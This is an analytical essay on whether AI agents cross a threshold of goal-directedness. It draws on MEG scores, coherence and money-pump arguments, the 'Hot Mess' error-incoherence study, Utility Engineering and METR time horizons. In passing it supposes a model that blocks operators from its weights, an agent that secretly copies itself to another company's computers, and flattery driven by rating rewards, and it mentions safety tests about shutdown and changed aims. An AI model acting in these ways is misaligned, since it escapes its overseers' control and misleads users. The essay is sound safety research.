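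Suppose a mouse can visit any of eight shelves. Four hold cheese, and one of those four holds brie. If the mouse always goes to the brie, its MEG is 1 bit for "get cheese", because that goal narrows eight shelves to four, and 3 bits for "get brie", because that goal picks out the exact shelf. Another mouse that chooses at random among the four cheese shelves also scores 1 bit for "get cheese", but only 0.08 bits for "get brie".

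The measure can therefore distinguish a mouse that wants brie from one that wants any cheese, provided they behave differently. If the only cheese in the shop is brie, both goals lead to the same shelf and both mice score 3 bits. An experimenter could add cheddar, but if the mouse chose the brie, she still wouldn't know whether it wants any brie or only that brand. However many experiments she runs, her description of the mouse's goal will be incomplete.

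The same problem appeared in MacDermott and colleagues' simulated world. When they widened the goal from one square to as many as four, the agents still went to the nearest goal squares. The agents scored lower for the goal the researchers had set than for the narrower goal of reaching only those nearest squares. Someone who inferred the agents' goal from the highest score would pick the narrower goal, which the researchers had not set.

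Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are weaker. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering is as good a way to get cheese as any other, and say that the definition would count the mouse as goal-directed. But, as they acknowledge in a footnote, MEG gives this mouse a score of zero. They reply that zero is also the highest score possible there, so it doesn't prove that the mouse has no interest in cheese. This is true, but MacDermott and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They describe MEG as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness.

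Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid and let each watch the other. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first thinks the second will do. The calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This matters for AI agents, which often work alongside people and other agents. But the example shows only that goal-directedness is hard to compute. It could still be objective, just as there is a fact about whether it will rain on a given day next month even though nobody can calculate it.

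Looking inside a system may not settle how goal-directed it is, because some systems reach a goal without storing any description of it. Rajcic and Søgaard think mice can do this. They cite a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain cells in mice that track the animal's progress through a task.

### Scores that depend on a point of view

One reply is to accept that the measures are relative. A MEG score is always for a particular goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency in general is relative too. Before we can say whether a thermostat is an agent, we have to decide where it ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the thermostat causing its own actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these four choices a *reference frame*.

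Without some choice of frame, even a rock could count as wanting to roll downhill, an example much like Dennett's lectern. Abel and colleagues don't say which frame is right, but they suggest we might follow Dennett and choose the frame that best helps us predict and explain.

Rajcic and Søgaard could accept much of this. They say the measures aren't fundamentally misguided and may be useful in practice if researchers are open about their assumptions. But they deny that a score reveals a property the system has by itself.

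If they are right, no single score can separate tools from agents. With a threshold of 2 bits, for example, the mouse that always goes to the brie would be above the threshold if we described its goal as getting brie, and below it if we described its goal as getting cheese. A definitional threshold like that of Turing completeness can't depend on such a choice, because whether a machine is universal doesn't change with how we describe its goal.

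A relative measure can still reveal a sudden change. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train moving steadily alongside, but observers in either place will notice if it brakes hard. Similarly, if a mouse that had always chosen shelves at random suddenly started going to the brie every time, its score would jump from 0 to 1 bit for "get cheese" and from 0 to 3 bits for "get brie". If an AI's scores jumped at the same moment for every reasonable description of its goal, and for a wide range of starting situations, it would be hard to attribute the jump to the choice of description.

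Even if agency is relative to a frame, goal-directedness need not come in degrees. Under the definition that Abel and colleagues use, a system either is or isn't an agent within any one frame. Someone who believes in a threshold can therefore accept that agency is relative to a frame and still expect a sharp line within the frame that matters for safety, though they would have to say which frame that is and why.

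The objection applies less to a mechanistic threshold, because a system could rank predicted outcomes even if nobody could say exactly which ones it prefers. But none of these measures tests for this ranking directly. A mouse that ranks outcomes gets the same MEG as one that has memorised the right turns if they make the same choices. Arghal and colleagues found signs of plans in one model, but they didn't have a series of models to compare it with.

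Practical thresholds already depend partly on people, so it does little harm if the measure does too. One of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is a language model that tries to stop its operators from getting administrator access to its weights. A developer worried about this can score each new model for that goal and investigate when the score rises, without first deciding whether the model really wants to keep people out. But this approach covers only the goals on the developer's list, so a model could score near zero while getting better every month at something nobody had thought of.

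## Whether more capable systems behave more coherently

*Coherence* is the degree to which a system's choices fit one consistent set of preferences. A route planner that books a trip in the morning and cancels it after lunch may be pursuing a goal both times, but the traveller is left with only a cancellation fee. People who expect a threshold often expect coherence to rise with capability, because inconsistency is wasteful and a more capable system should be better at avoiding waste.

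### Three cents poorer

Suppose an AI agent that reserves train seats prefers a window seat to an aisle seat, an aisle seat to a table seat, and a table seat to a window seat. It will pay one cent for any swap it prefers. Starting with a window seat, it pays a cent for a table seat, another for an aisle seat and a third to get the window seat back, so it has lost three cents and gained nothing. Economists call this a *money pump*, because anyone who notices the pattern can keep offering swaps until the agent has no money left. If the agent ranked the seats in any fixed order, it would reach its favourite in at most two swaps and then stop.

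A ranking isn't enough when results depend on chance. In the 1940s John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, we can describe the agent as *maximising expected utility*. We give each outcome a number, called its utility, multiply each number by the chance of that outcome, and add up the results for each option. The agent always chooses the option with the highest total. If arriving by noon has a utility of 10 and arriving later has a utility of 4, a train with a 60 per cent chance of arriving by noon is worth

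0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6

so the agent would rather take it than a coach worth 7.

Yudkowsky concluded that strong enough optimisers will look like expected-utility maximisers, but he didn't claim that they would be perfectly consistent. He argued that if people can foresee how an AI will waste money, the waste must be easy to find, so a powerful, general optimisation process should already have removed it. The AI may still make mistakes, but people shouldn't be able to predict them. Similarly, a club player can't predict where Deep Blue will go wrong, although a stronger chess program might.

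On this account, whether an AI looks coherent depends partly on the observer. As the AI became more capable, careful observers would still be able to predict its mistakes after careless observers no longer could. Any threshold would be a practical one, like the point at which an AI's plans become too complicated for its operators to check.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

In 2018 Rohin Shah objected that we can describe anything as maximising expected utility. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explained his objection with the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact twitches it makes and 0 to everything else, it maximises its utility. The agent on the train may likewise have wanted to try every seat and return to the window, in which case three cents was a fair price.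 Grace pointed out that an airline doesn't money-pump a passenger by flying her to Paris and back.

Shah also asked readers to imagine a world without chance, in which an AI could predict everything. In that world, the theorem would require little more of the AI than a consistent ranking of outcomes. It would be very odd if a consistent ranking alone implied that the AI would try to take over. Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed AI, but he thought the case for expecting this had to rest on something other than the theorem.

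Ronny Fernandez replied in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that Shah's argument was technically sound but missed an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. One possible connection is training, because developers often reward a system for results, such as a working program or a profit. A system that went round in circles would get poor results, and so would one that cared only about performing a particular series of twitches, so training would tend to change both. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, but the pressure comes from rewarding results, and an AI trained instead to twitch in a fixed pattern could be perfectly coherent and harmless.

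Grace's own reply was that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent some that fit. She imagined an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The owner now pays $1 a week more than at first and can't go to the classes. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted this, but if it actually wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it is wasting $52 a year by its own standards. The assistant, its owner and its developer would all have a reason to correct this, and a rival assistant that didn't waste money might replace it.

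She expected such corrections to make systems more goal-directed on average. A company that spends one week expanding into textiles and the next closing everything outside its main business makes little progress in either direction. It will have more effect on the world once it settles on one plan, whichever plan it chooses.

Grace didn't know how strong this pressure was, and noted that it hadn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. Her example was the *Allais paradox*. Offered £1 million for certain or a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, many people take the certain million. Offered an 11 per cent chance of £1 million or a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, many of the same people choose the £5 million gamble. No set of utilities fits both choices, because the second pair is the first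 pair with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million removed from each option.

### The egg and the wedding album

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, questioned whether the mathematics supports the argument. He found that none of the theorems people usually cite shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing a *dominated* strategy, meaning one that is worse than another in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof is not about losses. Arguments about bets that guarantee a loss, like the two tickets on tomorrow's rain, restrict what an agent can believe but not what it can prefer. The *complete class theorem* does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and free of cycles.

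An agent's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley gave the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If someone were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. But she might still prefer neither, because a dollar doesn't help her compare such different things. This gap makes her preferences incomplete, so no utility function can represent them.

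A trader could try to exploit the gap. He offers her the egg and a dollar. If she declines, he lets her choose between the album and the egg alone. She has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, so she might decline the first offer and then take the egg. She would end up with the egg when she could have had the egg and a dollar.

Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. After declining the egg with the dollar, she therefore takes the album. He proved that, if she knows what offers are coming and can think ahead, this policy protects her from every money pump of this kind and never makes her act against a preference. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has written a book on money pumps, argues that options no longer available shouldn't affect whether a choice is rational. Thornley answered that this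 principle is about rationality, whereas people who worry about AI need to know how it will behave, and an AI could follow the policy whether or not doing so is rational.

One reader called the post's title plainly false, since the theorems do concern coherence of some kind, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful AI with incomplete preferences. The reader also thought almost nobody had claimed that every advanced AI must maximise expected utility, since it is easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI that meets all four conditions except in one trivial case that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was rejecting the weaker claim that every agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

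Thornley is right that an AI can avoid being exploited without a utility function. But his policy wouldn't make an AI any less capable, and an AI with a few gaps in its preferences might still pursue most of its goals relentlessly. The reader's example also shows why exact coherence is a poor candidate for the threshold. Maximising expected utility is a definitional threshold, because an agent either meets all four conditions or doesn't. An AI could cross it by correcting one last trivial inconsistency, with no noticeable change.

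### What a small inconsistency costs

If coherence affects how an AI behaves, the size of its inconsistencies matters more than whether it has any. Suppose an agent collects coloured balls, and the number of blue balls it will trade for a red one depends on the wording of the offer. A trader can sell it a red ball using one wording, then buy the ball back for fewer blue balls using another.

| The most blue balls it will pay | The fewest it will accept | Its loss each time | Its loss after 100 times |
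|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 500 |
| 13 | 12 | 1 | 100 |
| 12.1 | 12 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's losses shrink steadily as the two prices get closer, with no point at which it suddenly becomes much harder to exploit. Thornley quotes a post that makes the same general point, that agents are vulnerable to money pumps only *to the extent* that they depart from the four conditions.

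The pressure to become consistent shrinks too. If each round of trading takes time and trouble worth half a blue ball to the trader, the agent that loses 0.1 isn't worth exploiting, and it may not be worth repairing either. If this argument is right, we should expect large inconsistencies to disappear quickly and small ones to last, perhaps for ever.

An agent that tries to correct its inconsistent preferences may not succeed. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, has no preference between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. The agent notices a conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences still form a cycle. If it pays a cent for each swap to something it prefers, going round the cycle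 now costs it two cents instead of three.

Some systems wouldn't try to correct their inconsistencies at all. Grace described a household robot with an enormous number of fixed responses, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy without checking whether its responses were consistent, and it would have no tendency to become more coherent. She placed real systems on something like a spectrum, from a thermostat to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She wasn't sure one spectrum was enough, because a system's consistency and its tendency to make itself more consistent could be separate properties.

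This second property could allow a mechanistic threshold. A system that began to examine and revise its own preferences might become more coherent much faster than one that relied on its developers to do so. When Grace and Shah discussed her essay, they agreed that a force probably pushes partly goal-directed systems to become more so, but neither knew how goal-directed a system must be before that force becomes strong. It might be substantial as soon as a system has any goals, or weak until the system is close to fully goal-directed. We would need evidence from real systems to find out which is true.

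### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, proposed in 2023 that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently, and are more of a "hot mess". To test this, he asked four people to list 60 AI models, living things, famous people and institutions, five others to rank the whole list by intelligence, and another six to rank it by coherence. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This is weak evidence, because people may know more about a government's contradictions than about a beetle's.

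He and his colleagues then tested language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). They divided a model's errors into *bias*, which is the same every time, and *variance*, which changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose one set of bathroom scales always reads 2 kilograms too heavy, and another reads 2 kilograms too heavy half the time and 2 kilograms too light the other half. The average squared error is 4 for both sets, but the first set's error is all bias, so its owner can correct it by subtracting 2 kilograms, while the second set's is all variance.

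error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

The first set has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second has one of 1. A third set that reads 3 kilograms too heavy half the time and 1 kilogram too heavy the other half has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, so its error is 5 and its error-incoherence is 0.2.

For an AI model, bias might mean consistently pursuing the wrong goal, and variance might mean failing in a different way each time. Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They collected at least 30 answers to each question, and on the multiple-choice tests they also varied the worked examples shown before the question.

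| Task | What counts as an error |
|---|---|
| GPQA (science) and MMLU (general knowledge) | Giving probability to the wrong multiple-choice answers |
| SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software | Failing some of the software's automatic tests |
| Questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its aims | Choosing an answer that developers consider unsafe |

They also asked the safety questions without multiple-choice options. With no single correct answer to compare against, they measured only how much the answers differed from each other. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about being disconnected.

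### The effect of length and size

On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Long reasoning usually indicates a hard question, so the cause might have been difficulty rather than length. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question into a shorter and a longer half, and did the same for SWE-bench using the number of actions. The longer halves were substantially more incoherent, although the models did about equally well in both.

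This comparison is the best evidence in the study because it holds the question constant. However, it doesn't prove that thinking for longer causes scattered errors. A model may instead think for longer because it has already gone wrong.

When the researchers used the companies' own settings to make models reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped much more. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 0.1, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.09. But an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

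The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, took to reason about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers described this trend as noisy.

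They also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a simple program that moves towards the lowest point of a curved surface by repeatedly stepping downhill. The surface was like a long, narrow valley in four dimensions. The researchers recorded 20,000 of the optimiser's runs, each 4,096 steps long, and trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each step from the current position. Each transformer then made its own runs of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points, adding each predicted step to its position before predicting the next.

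Larger transformers finished closer to the minimum, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Their endpoints were close to the minimum on average, but individual runs still tended to miss it. The researchers concluded that the transformers learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently. If this also happens in large models, an AI might have a settled goal for some time before it can pursue that goal reliably.

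As the transformers grew about a hundredfold in size, they improved smoothly at predicting the optimiser's steps. They did not suddenly become good optimisers at any size, though we might expect them to if there were a mechanistic threshold in that range. However, the researchers trained them only to copy individual steps and never rewarded them for reaching the bottom. Such training does little to teach a transformer to correct its own mistakes, so a different kind of training might produce a sharper change.

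### Why a better model can have a worse score

Error-incoherence can rise just because a model improves. Suppose a model's error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while its variance stays at 0.1. Its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, to 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5. The model's answers vary exactly as much as before, but it has stopped making many of its consistent mistakes. The score can rise even when the answers vary *less*:

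| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fewer consistent mistakes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Fewer mistakes of both kinds | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

On a single pass-or-fail test, such as one of the software tests in SWE-bench, a better model always has a higher error-incoherence until it stops failing altogether. If a model passes with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p*, its bias² is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. Raising the pass rate from 20 to 90 per cent therefore raises error-incoherence from 0.2 to 0.9.

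With many tests, error-incoherence can rise or fall as a model improves. If a model learns to pass all the easy tests every time but never passes the hard ones, its remaining errors are completely consistent and its error-incoherence falls to zero. This may help to explain the results for easy questions on MMLU. A large model that answers nearly all of them correctly may still get a few wrong every time, perhaps because the official answers are wrong.

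This problem affects comparisons between models of different sizes more than the comparison between shorter and longer answers. The models did about equally well in the shorter and longer halves, so better performance alone can't explain why the longer answers were more incoherent.

### What the critics say

The blogger RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argued that this definition of incoherence was uninteresting and that readers would confuse it with the ordinary meaning of the word. He also thought the study's conclusions about future AI didn't follow from its experiments, and wouldn't have followed even if the results had gone the other way. He was even more critical of Hägele and colleagues' blog post, which summarised the findings for a wider audience. The ICLR conference summary of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" where another version uses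 the more careful "error-incoherence".

The definition misses something important because it compares the results of different attempts and ignores how well organised each attempt is. Suppose an AI agent does what its developers ask in 999 runs out of 1,000, and in the other run carries out a long and skilful plan to copy itself onto another company's computers. If we score each run as a pass or a fail, its error-incoherence is 0.999, so a purposeful plan would be classed as random error because it happened only once.

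*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* makes the narrower objection that the experiments allow other conclusions, because the main experiment only groups questions by how long the models reasoned about them. The comparison of shorter and longer answers to the same question partly addresses this objection. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

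A critic gave Sohl-Dickstein the extreme case of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Variance makes up more than 99.9 per cent of this model's error, and the critic asked whether that was meant to be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein replied that it did seem a much better position to be in. His reply is reasonable, because bias here means distance from what the developers wanted, so a model with almost no bias does the right thing on average. He also said he trusts simple measurements of how errors change more than thought experiments about superintelligence.

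But the study doesn't show whether developers will reward AIs for the right thing. Hägele and colleagues believed that their tasks rewarded models for what people intended, and they warned that bias might come to dominate where rewards don't match intentions. If a company rewards an AI for customers' ratings when it wants honest advice, a more capable AI will flatter customers more consistently. The study's finding that variance often dominates applies to tasks where someone has already specified the goal well.

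A model can become less reliable as a task gets longer even while newer models manage longer tasks. As Carl Shulman pointed out, an AI that makes fewer mistakes at each step can complete much longer jobs. But its chance of making at least one mistake still rises with the length of the job. This answers a commenter on RobertM's post who found it hard to believe that models become less reliable on longer tasks, since AI companies are competing to raise their scores with METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete.

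### Models with consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. They examined the choices that language models said they would make in a wide range of situations. They wanted to know whether the models were just repeating opinions from their training data or had preferences that a single utility function could represent. They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. They also tested whether the models treated chance as expected-utility theory requires.

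One simple way to measure how coherent a model's preferences are is to count the cycles that a money pump could exploit. If we ask a model to choose between every pair of ten outcomes, it makes 45 choices. There are 120 ways to pick three outcomes, and each set of three could form a cycle like the one with the train seats. A model that chose at random would have about 30 cycles, while a model with a fixed ranking would have none. If the count fell from 30 to 12 and then to 1 as models improved, that would show coherence increasing gradually.

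Mazeika and colleagues argued that developers may need to change a model's underlying values, because correcting its outward behaviour might not be enough. Their argument assumes that the model's answers reveal something that guides its actions, but larger models might give more consistent answers for other reasons. A small model may misread a question or favour whichever option comes first, so part of the improvement could come from larger models making fewer of these errors. A large model may also have learned which answers people usually consider sensible, and could give them consistently without caring about the outcomes.

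*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* gives a more direct reason for caution. It found a consistent gap between recent models' stated preferences and what they work towards. Shah's objection also applies here. If a model's answers fit a utility function perfectly, this shows that the answers are consistent, but not that the model will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

Even so, *Utility Engineering* is evidence against the idea that language models have no stable preferences at all. It also fits Yudkowsky's prediction that obvious inconsistencies will disappear as systems improve. Hägele and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because their study measured how much of a model's remaining error changes from one attempt to the next, whereas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's choices fit together.

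A chess player can be coherent in one sense and incoherent in the other. She always prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, so her preferences never form a cycle. As a beginner, she lost most of her games by making the same mistake in the opening. After years of practice, she loses far less often, but through a different mistake each time, usually when a long game has tired her. Her preferences haven't changed, but variance now makes up a larger share of her error.

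Task length also matters. A model can state a preference in one step, but repairing software may take hundreds, and a mistake at any one can send it off course. The small transformers similarly learned to aim at the right place faster than they learned to reach it reliably. An AI could therefore have consistent preferences long before it could act on them for a month. If developers then gave it better ways to notice and correct its mistakes, it might get much better at achieving what it already preferred.

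## AI agents from 2023 to 2026 as a test of the threshold claim

In early 2023, most people who used AI asked it a question and read the answer. By late 2026, AI agents could work alone for hours, writing software, running it and fixing what went wrong. If capable systems cross a threshold of goal-directedness, some may have crossed it during these years. A jump in performance would be a weak sign of this, because jumps can have other causes.

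### From four minutes to a working day

METR introduced its main measure, the *time horizon*, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and use those times as the tasks' lengths. They then have an AI attempt each task several times, and fit a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The AI's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. This isn't how long the AI works, since it usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

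In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
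| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

The horizon hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then grew twelvefold in nine months. Several models released in that time had horizons in between, so the growth was fast but did not come in a single jump. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, each model's interval overlaps the next one's.

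In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow. METR reports that the correction cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to a fifth. The later figures in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has since carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

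On these figures, the best horizon more than doubled between November and February, but a doubling so close to the limit of METR's tasks is poor evidence that anything sudden happened inside the model. METR had only about 230 tasks. None took longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that it thought would take eight hours or more. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because removing its failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

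Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limitations puts them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require the AI to use a computer by looking at the screen. A model that seems close to a general optimiser when programming can therefore seem far from one when booking a holiday.

### A change of pace

METR's data fit accelerating growth better than a sudden jump. The longest time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The last figure is uncertain because METR's older set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period.

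Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines the results of many tests into one index, found a similar change. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. This is a change in the rate of improvement rather than a sudden jump in the score, but over several years a faster rate leads to a much higher score.

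A new mechanism could cause a change like this. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon released similar models. The gains arrived over many models and more than a year, while developers were also spending much more on training. This timing fits a gradual explanation as well as it fits a threshold explanation, in which the new training produced the first real planners.

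In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relies partly on another outlet's report, Faisal (2026) writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings, or just under five months. About half a year passed between METR's tests of Mythos Preview and Astra's release, so the increase can be explained without a jump between the two models.

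METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the blogger Zvi summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, capabilities had advanced at roughly twice their earlier rate, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi points out that the public models alone could suggest a single step up at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it, whereas including Anthropic's unreleased models shows a continuing acceleration. An outsider may therefore see a jump only because a company did not release the models in between.

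In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that time horizons measured on tests are a good guide to how AI performs at work. He argues that real tasks are messier, and that the length of task AI could do inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend. If he is right, even a genuine jump on METR's tasks might make little difference to real work.

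### A hundred steps without a mistake

Carl Shulman's point that small gains in accuracy make much longer jobs possible was about long chains of reasoning, but it applies directly to agents. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time has about a 0.6 per cent chance of finishing it (0.95¹⁰⁰).

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | Number of steps it completes half the time |
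|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

A company that tried the first agent on 100-step jobs would conclude that it was useless, while the third agent would complete most of them. The third agent does the same thing as the first with fewer mistakes, but someone who saw only these two might think it had acquired a new ability. The same improvement looks modest on 10-step jobs.

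Real agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake at one step in 100 but corrects nine out of ten does as well as one that makes a mistake at one step in 1,000. Learning to check its work could therefore raise an agent's success rate on 100-step jobs from 37 to 90 per cent without improving its accuracy at each step. METR's original paper attributed longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Greater reliability needs no new mechanism, but adapting to mistakes might need one.

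If an agent could recover from every mistake, longer jobs would take more time but would be no more likely to fail, and its horizon would have no limit. METR's note on limitations calls this a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. The horizon would then behave like the total in the series from Ruthenis's readers, which becomes unlimited when *r* reaches 1. METR's data up to March 2025 showed no sign of this, and an exponential curve fitted them much better than one that reaches infinity at a particular date.

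### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, as the amount of a radioactive substance does:

success rate = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*)

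where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. An agent with a horizon of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives an 80 per cent horizon of 0.32*h*.

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes. From this, Ord's model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes. For a 27-minute task, Ord's model predicts a success rate of 94 per cent rather than 80 per cent, so Opus 4.5 was much less reliable on short tasks than its success on long ones would imply under that model.

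Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second number, *k*:

success rate = 0.5^((*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. When *k* is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

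| Model of failure | Predicted 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Constant rate (*k* = 1) | 93 minutes |
| Typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | 44 minutes |
| Typical person (*k* = 0.37) | 14 minutes |

The reported 27 minutes lies between the last two. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human *k*, but Hamilton's estimate was about the same as those for other AI agents, which left Ord "pretty puzzled". The figures may be too noisy. METR draws the 50 and 80 per cent horizons from a single curve, so they aren't independent measurements. It also found that using other reasonable curves could increase recent models' 80 per cent horizons by up to a factor of two.

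Hamilton's finding across all the models matters more here than Opus 4.5's puzzling result. *k* hardly changed as models improved over the years. Newer agents failed in the same pattern as older ones, only more slowly. If one of them had been the first to plan properly and recover from its mistakes, we might expect the pattern to change, perhaps towards that of people.

This is some evidence against a mechanistic threshold in those years, but *k* may partly reflect the tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10 per cent chance in each minute of a hard one, and half its tasks are easy. Its average chance of failing is 5.5 per cent in the first minute. After 30 minutes, it hasn't yet failed in 74 per cent of the easy tasks but only 4 per cent of the hard ones. The average for the remaining tasks is therefore about 1.5 per cent a minute,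 although the agent hasn't become more careful. METR's data contain a similar mixture. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

### Are sudden abilities a trick of scoring?

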